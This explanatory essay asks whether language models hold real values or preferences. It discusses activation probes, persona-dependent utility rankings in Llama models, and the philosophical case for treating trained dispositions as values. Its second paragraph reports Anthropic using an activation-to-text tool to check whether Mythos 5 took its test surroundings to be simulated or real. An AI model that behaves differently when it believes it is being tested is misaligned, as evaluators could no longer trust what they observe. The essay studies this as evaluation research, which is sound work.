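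A probe may not be reading what the model wants. A model trained on human writing probably represents how good people consider an outcome, whatever its own aims, and the probe could be reading that instead. Better evidence would come from changing the activations and checking whether the model's choices also change, in tasks as well as in questionnaires.

Anthropic looked for Mythos 5's beliefs using a tool that turns the model's activations into written descriptions. Of 234 actions in which the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, 44 came with a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up descriptions. The replays are more informative about causes, since the researchers changed what the model read and observed what it did next.

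### One network, many rankings

Mazeika and colleagues also had a Llama model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Training can also change the ranking. When they retrained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent.

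Critics of the method can argue that a model's ordinary answers also come from playing a character, the helpful assistant it was trained to play. On this view, any well-played character gives consistent answers, even to questions it would rather decline. The utilities then describe what such an assistant would say when forced to choose, and give no evidence of what the system is trying to bring about.

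Mazeika and colleagues think that the models have acquired values of their own. A defender of that view can reply that the assistant is the character people use, and that a disposition produced by training is still real. Guala's account of preferences would let such a disposition count, since it doesn't require a human kind of mind, but the disposition must show up in choices as the agent's beliefs change. A ranking that appears only when a model has to answer "A" or "B" would hardly qualify.

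In the evidence so far, models have regular dispositions that carry over from one game to another, and from stated preferences to advice and refusals. But models have not worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly in forced-choice tests. A hospital that wants to know how a model weighs missed illnesses against false alarms should therefore infer this from the model's diagnoses and check whether the model took the patients to be real.
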